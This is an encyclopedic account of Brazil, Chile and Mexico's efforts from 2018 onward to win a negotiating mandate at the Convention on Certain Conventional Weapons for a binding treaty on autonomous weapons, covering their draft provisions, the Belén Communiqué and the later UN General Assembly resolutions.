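# Brazil, Chile and Mexico's push for a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

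## The consensus rule and the 2018 proposal by Austria, Brazil and Chile

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or harm civilians indiscriminately. Since 2014, its parties have also met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Brazil, Chile and Mexico are among the states that have pressed for a binding treaty on these weapons. From 2018 up to the convention's Review Conference of November 2026, they worked in changing combinations and with changing partners to persuade the other parties to agree to a mandate to move from discussion to negotiation. Austria, Brazil and Chile first put this request in writing in a short paper in August 2018.

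### How the convention makes law

A UN conference adopted the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* in Geneva on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force on 2 December 1983. The UN's treaty record now lists 128 parties. The convention's main text restricts hardly anything. Boulanin, Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and lethal autonomous weapon systems*, call it an umbrella treaty, to which states add protocols that each deal with one kind of weapon. The five protocols so far cover fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosives that a war leaves behind.

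A new protocol starts with a mandate, the decision that sets the task of a group of diplomats and experts. If the mandate is to negotiate, the group drafts a text, a conference of the parties adopts it, and each government then decides for itself whether to be bound. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, for example, was adopted on 13 October 1995 and entered into force on 30 July 1998. It has 109 parties, nineteen fewer than the convention.

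Under Article 8 of the convention, any party may propose an additional protocol at any time, as the UN's disarmament office explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*. If a majority of the parties agree, and at least eighteen of them, the UN must call a conference. The consensus rule comes from the rules of procedure that the parties adopt for their meetings and from the mandates they give, not from Article 8, which does not contain the word "consensus". The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which is open to every party, has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. That year the parties applied the Review Conference's rules to the group and instructed it to work, and to adopt its report, by consensus. The first paragraph of the United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) reproduces that decision.

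Consensus here means that a proposal passes if no participating state formally objects. A single government that opposes a treaty can therefore stop it at the first step by refusing the mandate to negotiate, without having to find fault with any article, because none has been written yet. If it allowed negotiations to go ahead, it could still block the adoption of the text, or decline to join the protocol after that.

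### Autonomy, critical functions, control

UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but the parties had no agreed definition of it in 2018. One common definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the law of armed conflict. *Addressing the Threat of Autonomous Weapons* (Bolton, Byrne et al., 2021) reports that the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one with autonomy in its "critical functions", meaning that it can select targets, which includes searching for and tracking them, and attack them without human intervention. Autonomy in other functions does not count, so a crude machine that cannot move may qualify, while a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself does not if it fires only at a target that a person has picked.

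Treaty supporters want to require "meaningful human control" over those functions. Roughly, this means that people must understand the weapon and the situation in which they use it, exercise judgement about the attack, and have some power to intervene. States disagree about how much of each is necessary, and when. In 2018 the GGE's chair, the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill, put the competing terms in a grid, with qualifiers such as "meaningful", "appropriate" and "sufficient" on one side and nouns ranging from "participation" to "decision" on the other. He also charted the points at which humans can exert control, from research and testing through deployment to use and the option to abort. Two delegations could both endorse human control while one meant thorough testing and the other meant an officer able to call off the strike.

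### The text of the proposal

Austria called for a negotiating mandate at the GGE's April 2018 session, according to *Report on Activities* by Mary Wareham (2018), who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a ban. At the August session, Austria, Brazil and Chile submitted a working paper titled "Proposal for a Mandate to Negotiate a Legally-binding Instrument …" (CCW/GGE.2/2018/WP.7). The instrument would address the legal, humanitarian and ethical concerns about LAWS.

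The paper was in circulation by Wednesday 29 August 2018, when Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign, endorsed the proposal from the floor during the debate on options. It had probably not been out for long, since the United Nations report of the session lists it, under a second number (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.14), among the documents of 27–31 August. UNODA's online index dates the paper 8 April 2018, but it gives that date for all of the year's working papers, including those for August.

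The proposed mandate is a single sentence. Under it, the November 2018 meeting of the parties would set up an open-ended expert group "to negotiate a legally-binding instrument", whose purpose would be "to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions" of LAWS. The most important word was "negotiate", because the existing mandate only let the group explore options. "Open-ended" means that any party could take part. "Legally-binding instrument" rules out a declaration or a code of conduct but leaves open whether the result would be a sixth protocol or some other treaty. The three states did not define "meaningful" or "critical functions", so the negotiators would have had to. Austria, Mexico and four other states had used nearly the same formula for cluster munitions in 2006.

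Mexico did not sign the 2018 paper, but it called for a negotiating mandate in the debate of 29 August, according to *New law needed now* (Acheson 2018), written for the disarmament monitor Reaching Critical Will. By Wareham's list, Mexico declared its support for a ban on 13 April 2016, a day before Chile and well before Brazil (November 2017) and Austria (April 2018).

### A duty instead of a list

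The convention's protocols on weapons such as blinding lasers ban a specific type of weapon or limit its use. Austria, Brazil and Chile instead proposed a positive duty for states to keep human control over selecting and attacking targets, whatever the machine's design.

Requiring meaningful human control had a practical advantage over banning a class of weapons. A ban has to describe what it forbids, and the GGE had found LAWS very hard to describe in technical terms. Its report notes that autonomy is a spectrum, that its degree can vary between functions of the same weapon, and that the understanding of it shifts as technology advances. A list of forbidden machines would therefore soon be out of date. A rule about what humans must do would last longer, but the difficulty would then be defining "meaningful".

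Human Rights Watch argued that the choice made little difference to the result. It told the GGE that a requirement of meaningful human control is "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". If every use of force must be under human control, nobody may lawfully use a weapon that excludes it. Brazil evidently agreed. In October 2018, at the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, its delegates presented the proposal first as a "positive obligation" and then, nineteen days later, as an obligation to outlaw any weapon system without human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* (2018) includes both statements.

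An anti-tank artillery shell that delegates examined in the GGE that year tests the argument. It is very probably the "sensor-fuzed munition" that *A call for more engaged technologists, and dialogue instead of monologues* (Surber, 2018) lists as a Swedish contribution. Soldiers choose the target area and fire. The shell releases two sub-munitions, whose heat and radar sensors scan a circle 200 metres across. A sub-munition strikes if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can steer or stop it after release. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Its presenter argued that its precision gave it a smaller footprint than an ordinary explosive warhead.

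If meaningful control includes the power to call off an attack until the last moment, the duty bans this shell outright, because no crew can ever have that power over it, and Human Rights Watch is right. But if a commander has enough control when he knows what the sensors react to and picks a time and place where only enemy tanks will be under them, the duty only limits how the army uses the shell. The army could lawfully fire it at an armoured column in open country, but not at a road where trucks and buses may pass. The equivalence therefore holds only for weapons that humans cannot control under any circumstances, and the number of such weapons depends on the definition of control, which the three states left open.

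A duty to control the use of force also does not by itself forbid anyone from developing or building a machine that cannot be controlled. Human Rights Watch seems to have noticed this, since it ended the same statement by asking for both a guarantee of control and a prohibition on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons.

### The line-up in August 2018

Support for a treaty was broad. The Non-Aligned Movement, the largest bloc of states at the UN, had submitted a paper in March calling for a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. The African Group had recommended in April that states conclude such an instrument "at the earliest", and said they should ban weapons outside human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Majority call to negotiate a new treaty* reported that 88 states attended the August session and that a majority of them favoured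 starting negotiations in 2019.

That majority rests partly on the group statements. Surber, who followed the session for the ICT4Peace Foundation, names 26 governments that insisted on a binding instrument, and Wareham's tally from May lists 32 that wanted new law. Reaching a majority requires adding governments that belonged to the two groups but had not spoken for themselves. The Campaign knew this and invited those governments to confirm the group positions in national statements. China is on the lists, but it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons, not their development or production, and it defined those weapons narrowly. Boulanin and colleagues give five characteristics from the Chinese paper, including that nobody can stop the attack after activation and that the machine can evolve.

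France and Germany proposed a compromise, a political declaration without legal force. It would affirm that humans make the final decisions on the use of force and keep control over autonomous weapons. A code of conduct and a body to review new technology might follow. They argued that a declaration would send an immediate signal and give the CCW time for deeper work, and some delegations accepted it as a step toward a treaty. Germany also suggested a softer mandate, under which the GGE would spend 2019 "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". Acheson criticized the declaration on tactical grounds, arguing that because the CCW works by consensus, the United States and Russia could block a declaration as easily as a treaty, and that both had said they would.

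Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States refused everything beyond further discussion. *Mind the downward spiral* (Acheson, 2018) and the Campaign both list these five states, though a few days earlier Acheson had put Australia among the apparent supporters of a declaration. The five also wanted the GGE to explore the "benefits" of autonomous weapons. The United States had submitted a paper on the weapons' humanitarian benefits in the spring. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, with Costa Rica, Cuba and Ecuador, repeatedly objected to any mention of such benefits in the conclusions.

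### Too early, and no definition

The five called concrete measures "premature". In October, Russia called the whole issue "extremely premature and speculative". Some delegations complained in the GGE that there were no working samples to study, and some added that existing law was enough in any case.

Acheson answered that governments had heard the same word about landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, usually from the states that made or used them. Acheson also argued that the treaty was meant to prevent the weapons, so waiting for them to appear on the battlefield would defeat its purpose. This is a good reply to the claim that a weapon must exist before states can make rules about it. But the delegations disagreed about whether the weapons were still hypothetical. Some held that existing weapons were outside the discussion, and others that the systems in question already existed.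 The anti-tank shell favours the second view, and with it the case for acting. It also explains some of the reluctance, because a state that had such shells would be negotiating about its own equipment.

The objection about definitions was more serious. Boulanin and colleagues report that the United States and Russia did not want to open negotiations before the GGE had a working definition and a shared understanding of the problem. Finland, which belonged to neither camp, also held that states should not ban LAWS without agreed characteristics. Gill tried to get round the disagreement by offering four approaches to characterising the weapons, but the states could not settle on one. One definition that delegations suggested covered any system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, which would include the anti-tank shell. Another excluded the shell because it covered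 only unmanned devices "other than ammunition" that work without any participation of an operator.

Treaty supporters replied that definitions should be settled in negotiations. Wareham said this about meaningful human control, and some delegations in the GGE argued more generally that policy should drive definitions, not the reverse. This argument has considerable merit, because a treaty definition determines what each state must give up, and a government can hardly judge a definition before it knows which rule will go with it. Demanding a definition first could also delay negotiations indefinitely, since a state could raise a new objection to every draft. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the GGE did not include a characterization of the weapons in a final report until September 2026.

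Still, the reply had to persuade all five objecting states, not just most delegations, and the objectors lost nothing by continuing to object.

### Ten days become seven

Gill circulated draft conclusions on the evening of 29 August, the day of the debate on options. The draft already recommended another ten days of talks under the old mandate. Delegations began to negotiate in earnest on Thursday, but over the draft. Acheson (2018) wrote in *Effectuating our intention* that some proposed so many changes that they "essentially rewrote the document". Delegations argued over the alleged benefits of autonomous weapons, over definitions, and over whether human rights law belonged in the text. Friday's meeting ran eight hours over time, ending at 1:10 a.m. on Saturday 1 September according to Surber and at 1:15 according to the Campaign.

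The delegations agreed on ten "possible guiding principles", among them that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. On the mandate, they agreed only that the GGE should continue for ten days in 2019, again by consensus, with no instruction to negotiate. The proposal of Austria, Brazil and Chile appears in two places in the United Nations report. The main part mentions it as one option among several and refers to "human control", omitting the word "meaningful". The full sentence is near the end of an annex that the chair prepared under his own responsibility, next to the German alternative.

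The annual meeting of the parties on 21–23 November 2018 had to make the decision. Before the meeting, the Campaign asked for at least four weeks of talks and a sixth protocol by 2020. Some states wanted twenty days, while others pointed to the cost of sending delegations. The secretariat had budgeted only five days for the subject, a figure raised in the GGE in August. No state opposed continuing the talks. The meeting closed at 11:55 on the Friday night, having agreed to seven days of talks for 2019, three fewer than the GGE had recommended.

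Russia brought that number down. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) blames Russia alone, and Boulanin and colleagues, who were not campaigning, also write that Russia insisted on the cut. The list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia spoke fourteen times during the adoption of the final report, though not only about the cut, since it was also trying to remove incendiary weapons from the next year's agenda.

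Russia blocked the consensus needed for a negotiating mandate, as Arms Control Today reported, but the United States, Israel, Australia and South Korea had also declared that they could not support negotiating a treaty, and any one of them could have blocked the proposal alone. The Group of Governmental Experts was to continue considering options at meetings on 25–29 March and 20–21 August 2019, under a chair from Macedonia, which was soon to be renamed North Macedonia.

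## The treaty elements of 2021 and 2022 and the failed Review Conference

In 2019 the parties required the GGE to work on the "clarification, consideration and development of aspects of the normative and operational framework", in addition to exploring options. This meant deciding how far existing law needed additions. The group had to send its recommendations to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Brazil, Chile and Mexico used the time before the conference to expand the single sentence of 2018 into treaty provisions.

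### From the Rio Seminar to the joint paper

Brazil began with a seminar at its Naval War College in Rio de Janeiro on 20 February 2020. FUNAG, a foundation attached to the Brazilian foreign ministry, published the proceedings as *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. One panel, moderated by a Chilean diplomat, debated whether a new protocol was needed. Its speakers included a Russian foreign ministry official, a Red Cross lawyer and the head of Austria's disarmament department.

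In August 2020 Brazil submitted two papers to the GGE. In one, it called for a new CCW protocol and saw no point in waiting for the technology to mature, because it would keep changing for as long as states discussed it. In the other, it defended "human control" rather than "human judgment" as the standard. Brazil argued that judgment is subjective, while control has a physical form in the weapon's interface and modes of operation. A weapon might, for example, require a supervisor's password before it switches to fully autonomous mode. Because a crew under missile attack has no time to decide on every shot, Brazil also proposed "greater flexibility" for defence and tighter control over attacks, especially in populated areas.

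The pandemic then disrupted the talks. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) reports that 56 of the then 125 parties took part in the September 2020 session, many in Geneva and the others online. At least 30 of the 46 states that spoke used the term "human control", and at least 16 of those said "meaningful human control". Russia did not attend, and later insisted that the partly online meeting had "no official status". That dispute helped delay the 2020 annual meeting.

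In June 2021 Brazil, Chile and Mexico circulated a joint paper titled "Elements for a Future Normative Framework Conducive to a Legally Binding Instrument …". They formally introduced it on 5 August, at the first of the GGE's three sessions that year. Human Rights Watch cited it as an example of proposals that went further and were more specific than those of 2020. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (later Stop Killer Robots) praised the three states' "clinical dissection" of the problem in *Momentum towards a new legal framework* (2021).

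The three usually spoke as a group at the September session. According to a briefing paper by Human Rights Watch (2021), they wanted to prohibit systems that make life-and-death decisions, lack human control, leave nobody responsible, or are too complex for a person to understand or explain. They also submitted a paper on ethics with Austria, Ireland, Luxembourg and New Zealand. It is one of two joint contributions by these seven states in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The seven distinguished between whether an army can lawfully use a weapon and whether it should use it at all.

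A year later Chile and Mexico, without Brazil, turned the elements into a draft, *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022, CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.5), which opens by stating that it is based on the 2021 paper. The draft keeps the September 2021 list's bans on uncontrollable and inexplicable weapons. It moves responsibility out of the prohibitions into a separate duty to investigate and punish, and no longer specifically bans machines that make life-and-death decisions.

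### What the 2022 draft would prohibit

The proposal would bar states from developing or using weapons with autonomous functions "that cannot be controlled by humans". This clause turns the 2018 formula into a ban and extends it to development, but still not to production or transfer. It ends with the words "therefore subject to cognitive and epistemological limitations", and it is unclear whether the limitations are the machine's or the operator's.

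The draft also bans weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. These include weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military objective, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Existing law already forbids their use, and Argentina and 22 other states' *Working paper* (2022), which Chile and Mexico co-sponsored, describes them as "de facto already prohibited". The clause would therefore add little except an explicit ban on developing them.

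The prohibition on weapons whose effects humans cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain could reach much further. It might cover a weapon that has an off switch and hits the right targets in every test, if no engineer can explain why its image recognition picks them. But the clause refers to the weapon's effects, not how it selects targets, so a government could reply that knowing what the warhead does and how often the weapon hits is explanation enough. It is also unclear whether a weapon has to fail all three criteria or only one, and who decides what is "sufficient".

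The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the Group of 10, a group of mostly Latin American states, want a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Chile and Mexico did not include one in their draft, so an army could use an autonomous weapon that targets soldiers if it met all the other conditions. They did not explain the omission, but it may have made the draft easier to accept, since France, the Netherlands and Switzerland had disputed the legal feasibility of such limits in 2021.

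### Operators, commanders and reviewers

Under the draft, the human operator of a weapon that remains lawful must know the situation well enough to approve the context of its use. The operator must also be certain that there are adequate limits on where and for how long the weapon operates, and that it identifies, selects and attacks targets reliably and predictably. The weapon must not be able to change its mission parameters without human validation. The operator must supervise it constantly, be able to interrupt and deactivate it, and check that any automatic shut-off works.

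The power to interrupt settles a question that the 2018 proposal left open. The anti-tank shell that the GGE examined that year would seem to violate the rule, because nobody can stop it after release. Its defenders' one remaining argument would be that the draft requires intervention only "where necessary", and that it is unnecessary during a flight of a few seconds over a known tank column.

Under the accountability clause, states should have the means to investigate, prosecute and punish violations, and commanders and operators must make sure they can comply with the law. This partly addresses the worry that a court could not convict a commander for something the commander could not foresee. If operators must be certain of a weapon's reliability before they use it, launching it without that certainty is itself a breach. But the clause does not mention programmers or manufacturers, and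 it uses "should" where the prohibitions use "shall".

The paper's strictest provisions cover weapons reviews, the legal checks a state carries out before it adopts a new weapon. Reviewers must examine reliability and predictability, and confirm the intended use and adequate limits on the weapon's tasks and types of targets. They should refuse approval when there "might be less than full certainty" about any of these. Read literally, this would stop almost every weapon, autonomous or not, since no test can prove that a machine will never fail. In practice, much would depend on the reviewers, who work for the government that wants the weapon.

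### Two test cases

Chile and Mexico did not apply their clauses to particular weapons, so the following analysis of how the wording would affect two generic designs is this report's own.

Some ships carry a gun that protects them against missiles. In automatic mode, its radar detects an incoming missile and the gun fires within seconds. None of the three prohibitions obviously applies, because the crew can switch the gun off, its targets are military, and its range limits the area of fire. The duty of constant supervision is harder to meet. A sailor can watch the screen and turn off automatic mode when a friendly aircraft approaches, but can hardly assess and cancel each burst. The gun complies if "interrupt" means shutting down the system, but probably does not if it means stopping every engagement in time.

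The operator must also be "certain" that the gun identifies targets reliably, but no officer could honestly claim to be. It is also unclear whether the gun would change its "mission parameters" by changing the order in which it shoots at five incoming missiles. Brazil's 2020 paper would have restricted this weapon less because the weapon is defensive. The 2022 draft accepts that control may vary between stages of development and use, but it does not distinguish between defence and attack.

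A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Soldiers who launch one to search a large area for armoured vehicles for several hours do not know which vehicle it will hit, or when and where. Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023) treats this as the central problem with such weapons, and Brazil had made the same point in 2020. The munition can satisfy the ban on weapons that cannot be directed at "a specific military objective" if any enemy tank in the area counts as one, but not if the soldiers must have a particular tank in mind.

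The operator's duties matter more here than the bans. Two hours after launch, a tank may have stopped beside a hospital or its crew may be surrendering, so an assessment made at launch may be out of date. The operator must supervise constantly and be able to interrupt the attack, which requires a working radio link and a view of the area. If the enemy jams the link and the munition does not abandon the attack, its use violates the draft. A twenty-minute search of an empty valley with a live video feed would probably comply, but a long search by the same aircraft without a link would not. Cases in between depend on what counts as an "adequate" limit on space and time, and the draft gives neither a number nor a method for deciding this.

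### Does existing law suffice?

Chile and Mexico gave four reasons for a binding treaty. The central one concerns the basic rules of international humanitarian law, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions in attack. States wrote these rules when humans made the necessary value judgements at the moment they used force. Chile and Mexico argued that because autonomous weapons remove the human from that moment, the rules still apply but are no longer enough.

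The conclusion does not follow for every weapon, because a commander can make the judgement beforehand for a small area and a short time, as an artillery officer does. The argument is stronger the longer a weapon operates and the more its surroundings can change. The paper also has an internal tension, because Chile and Mexico hold that IHL already implicitly requires meaningful human control. If so, a treaty would mainly write down existing law. That would still be useful, because other states read the law differently. Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* reports that France, Japan, Russia and the United States maintained in 2021 that IHL does not explicitly require human involvement.

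They also argue that IHL concentrates on the use of weapons, while many of the risks of autonomy arise earlier, in design and programming, so new rules should cover the weapon's whole life. Opponents can answer that Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires states to review new weapons. But India told the GGE that such reviews are a national matter, which leaves each government to set its own standard.

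The fragmentation argument is that if states regulate autonomy in weapons only at home, their rules will differ, so they need an international benchmark. The premise is plausible, but it supports any common standard, including a voluntary one. A treaty would also oblige states to follow the standard.

The last reason is that the CCW is the right forum. It exists to develop the law on weapons that may be excessively injurious or indiscriminate, and weapons with autonomous functions are, or could become, weapons of that kind. The United States would dispute that description, since it argued that autonomous weapons can be more accurate and can protect soldiers.

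India, Russia and the United States led the opposition to new law. The American delegation said existing international humanitarian law, with national measures to implement it, was sufficient, and that handing some tasks to machines could improve compliance. It promoted a voluntary code of conduct. Russia opposed any new norms but would accept a manual or a compendium of existing rules. Portugal had proposed such a compendium without ruling out a treaty, and several opponents of a treaty welcomed the idea. Austria replied that academics and civil society had already done this work, and the Philippines called the compendium a "distraction".

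Human Rights Watch answered that the disagreement was itself a reason for a treaty, quoting the ICRC's warning that some states might develop and use weapons that others consider unlawful. This is a good reply to anyone who says that the law is clear, but it does not show that a treaty would end the disagreement, since governments with the more permissive reading could decline to join. Human Rights Watch also cited the protocol against blinding lasers, which states adopted despite having disagreed about whether existing law allowed the weapons. The precedent shows that the convention can act before a weapon is in wide use, but only when no party is determined to prevent it.

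It also argued that machines cannot recognise surrender or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. Better technology could weaken that argument, but the arguments from accountability and ethics are more durable. Even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong people, and someone must be held responsible for those deaths. Accuracy also would not settle the seven states' question of whether to use the weapon at all.

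Supporters of a treaty could also accept a code of conduct. In a 2020 paper, Brazil saw a use for political declarations and corporate codes, and Argentina and 22 other states accepted voluntary measures as a complement to binding rules but not as a replacement. The main dispute was over whether voluntary measures would be the final result.

### December 2021

From 2 to 8 December 2021, the GGE met for the last time before the Review Conference. Its Belgian chair, Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a gradual approach in which the parties would record their progress in a political declaration and adopt a new mandate to work towards an "instrument on the regulation of weapons systems".

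Bruun recounts that India, Turkey and the United States thought the draft declaration went too far. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, along with Austria and Ireland, objected to a weaker one that would only repeat the guiding principles, which numbered eleven by 2019. Most delegations supported a broader mandate, and the three Latin American states wanted it to allow negotiation of a treaty. The United States objected that the mandate should not prejudge the outcome, and some delegations thought the word "instrument" did so. Russia rejected the chair's plan entirely and wanted to renew the 2019 mandate. A majority favoured "human control" as agreed language, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those that had opposed it.

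The chair unsuccessfully appealed for "constructive ambiguity". The GGE agreed on only a few paragraphs and made no recommendation on its future. The substantive text became a chairperson's summary, which has less authority. Many delegations considered Russia a significant obstacle, but a treaty mandate would not have passed even without Russia, because other states also objected.

The Review Conference of 13–17 December adopted a compromise that delegations had worked out informally. The GGE would "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", and could use the convention's existing protocols as an example. This gave treaty supporters a reason to submit draft articles, as Chile and Mexico did the following year, but committed no one to negotiate them. The group received ten days for 2022, although most delegations had wanted fifteen or twenty. Brazil, Chile, Mexico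 and thirteen other states complained in a joint statement, saying that governments should use a veto "responsibly and seldom".

### A Brazilian chair

On 11 February 2022 the parties appointed the Brazilian ambassador Flávio Soares Damico to chair the GGE, according to the report of the Group of Governmental Experts on LAWS (2022). They used a silence procedure, in which a nomination passes unless someone objects. The group met in March and July, and Damico arranged informal meetings in between. Stop Killer Robots' *Growing Consensus on Policy at UN Discussions on AWS* (2022) reported that many states at the early June meetings were sceptical of proposals for non-binding principles and practices.

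Brazil did not sponsor the Chile–Mexico draft or the paper by Argentina and 22 other states. The chairmanship may be the reason, since a chair seeking consensus has reason to avoid taking sides, but this is conjecture, and neither paper mentions it. Brazil may also have disagreed with the substance of the Chile–Mexico draft, which lacks the latitude for defensive weapons that Brazil had asked for in 2020. Brazil apparently also stayed out of the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which 70 states, including Chile and Mexico, joined at the UN General Assembly that October.

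Damico remained chair in 2023. *Report on the GGE Virtual Informal Consultation* (Varella, 2023) describes his plan to open the March session with delegations presenting their proposals, including those from the year before. The GGE's work in 2022 and 2023 did not lead to a negotiating mandate.

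## The Belén Communiqué of 2023 and the move beyond the convention

In Geneva, any party opposed to a treaty could stop the others from negotiating one. In February 2023 Costa Rica hosted a conference where states in its region could agree on a position outside Geneva. Russia and the United States attended only as observers.

### Two meetings in Costa Rica

The Costa Rican government organised the conference with FUNPADEM, a local peace foundation. It took place on 23 and 24 February in La Ribera de Belén, near San José. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, an article by Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, describes it as the first regional meeting of governments on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines and Switzerland sent observers. Izumi Nakamitsu,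 the UN's disarmament chief, and Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, the president of the ICRC, told the delegates they wanted a binding treaty.

Stop Killer Robots had scheduled its own global meeting for the three days before the conference, and 68 campaigners from 29 countries attended (Human Rights Watch, *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots*, 2023). Christian Guillermet-Fernández, Costa Rica's vice minister for multilateral affairs, told the closing session that his government could not wait any longer. Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, recalls that Docherty presented a study of possible forums for a treaty to the campaigners, and highlights from it to the governments at the conference. The study set out the drawbacks of the CCW's consensus rule and the advantages of negotiating through the UN General Assembly or independently.

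Accounts differ on how many states endorsed the resulting communiqué. Human Rights Watch wrote "more than 30". Spoljaric Egger's statement in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *ICRC president calls for new binding international constraints* gives 33, as do most press and campaign accounts. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023) also gives 33, but names only 29 participating states from the region. Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 independent states, and the four missing from the list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. Either these four joined without attending, or "33" is shorthand for the whole region. The communiqué has no list of signatories. Thirty-three is the best available figure, although only 29 states appear by name.

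Brazil, Chile and Mexico are among the 29. Docherty and Wareham report that Mexico, like Trinidad and Tobago, welcomed the possibility of action in other venues, notably the General Assembly or the UN Human Rights Council, but they mention no separate initiative by Brazil or Chile. The text also reflects the three states' earlier work. The delegates recalled that "a group of States" had presented "elements for a future normative framework", which is almost the title of the joint paper of 2021.

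### The text of the communiqué

The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the Secretary-General's collection of governments' views, reproduces the full communiqué. The communiqué has eight introductory paragraphs and four proposed actions. The delegates began with the challenges that new technologies pose to international peace and security. They wanted stronger international law to prevent displacement, civilian injuries and deaths, and the destruction of civilian property.

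The delegates called it "paramount" to maintain meaningful human control, both to prevent the further dehumanization of warfare and to ensure that individuals and states answer for what their weapons do. They did not define the term or set out duties for operators or commanders like those in the previous year's Chile–Mexico draft. Two days was hardly enough time for more than thirty governments to settle such details.

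The communiqué's first action is to collaborate to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding instrument with "prohibitions and regulations" for "autonomy in weapons systems". The last phrase makes it unnecessary to decide which machines count as autonomous weapons. "Prohibitions and regulations" refers to what diplomats call the two-tier approach, under which a treaty would ban some weapons and limit the use of the rest. The delegates did not say which weapons belong in which tier. UNA-UK's *33 states call for urgent negotiation of new international law* (2023) took the phrase as a sign that the 33 states wanted to ban certain systems, such as those that target humans. That goes further than the text, which does not mention a ban on systems that target humans. Chile and Mexico had also left such a ban out of their own draft.

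The commitment is also looser than most accounts suggest. In its literal wording, the delegates only "acknowledge the need for further actions to" collaborate on negotiations and to "commit to actively participate" in advancing common positions. The communiqué still clearly favours a binding treaty, especially compared with two other texts from the same month. On 16 February the United States had proposed a political declaration of non-binding guidelines on military AI, and a conference in The Hague had ended with a "call to action" that, according to the Netherlands, 57 countries endorsed. Governments could sign either without accepting any new law.

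The communiqué sets no timetable and does not choose a forum. It mentions venues only in the final action, where the delegates planned to develop recommendations for the CCW "and other multilateral forums". Leaving the forum open probably helped them agree. Mexico was open to other venues, whereas Argentina told the Secretary-General a year later that the CCW was the appropriate forum, though discussion elsewhere might be useful.

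### The texts that followed

The British campaign group Article 36 argued in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) that the conference had made political work outside the CCW normal and had brought in Caribbean states that are not parties to the CCW. Non-parties can observe the GGE but have no part in its decisions. The Caribbean states stayed involved after the conference, with the Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, and Trinidad and Tobago co-sponsoring the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons later that year.

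The Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo produced the first follow-up on 25 March 2023, extending the Belén position to Andorra, Portugal and Spain. The leaders copied most of the communiqué and added references to human rights law, the rights of victims and the responsibility of non-state armed groups. They were less insistent on speed. SEGIB's *Comunicado especial sobre el impacto social y humanitario de las armas autónomas* (2023), the Spanish original, calls for promoting "la negociación" of a binding instrument, and the word "urgent" appears at that point only in the UN's English translation. Brazil, Chile and Mexico were among the 22 states that submitted this text to the Secretary-General in 2024.

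In 2023, the General Assembly of the Organization of American States and the Central American Parliament also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons, and the Central American Integration System issued a communiqué. In *Regulating autonomous weapons*, the ICRC's director for the Americas cited all three as proof of the region's commitment to address the humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns. They were political commitments that did not oblige any government to open negotiations, and the Central American Parliament can only make recommendations to governments.

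The ICRC's director urged a conference of Caribbean states to adopt a strong declaration in favour of negotiating and adopting new law. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration, which Stop Killer Robots praised in *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025), alongside the Belén text and one from the West African bloc ECOWAS.

### Three resolutions in New York

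In the General Assembly's 2023 general debate, Costa Rica announced that it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico, in line with the Belén Communiqué. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament and decides by vote, adopted the text on 1 November. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (United Nations, 2023) acknowledges the contribution of the Costa Rican conference in its preamble. Two more resolutions followed, and Austria introduced all three.

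| Resolution | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | General Assembly (for–against–abstaining) | Sponsors among the three states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Mexico |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Brazil, Mexico |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Brazil, Mexico |

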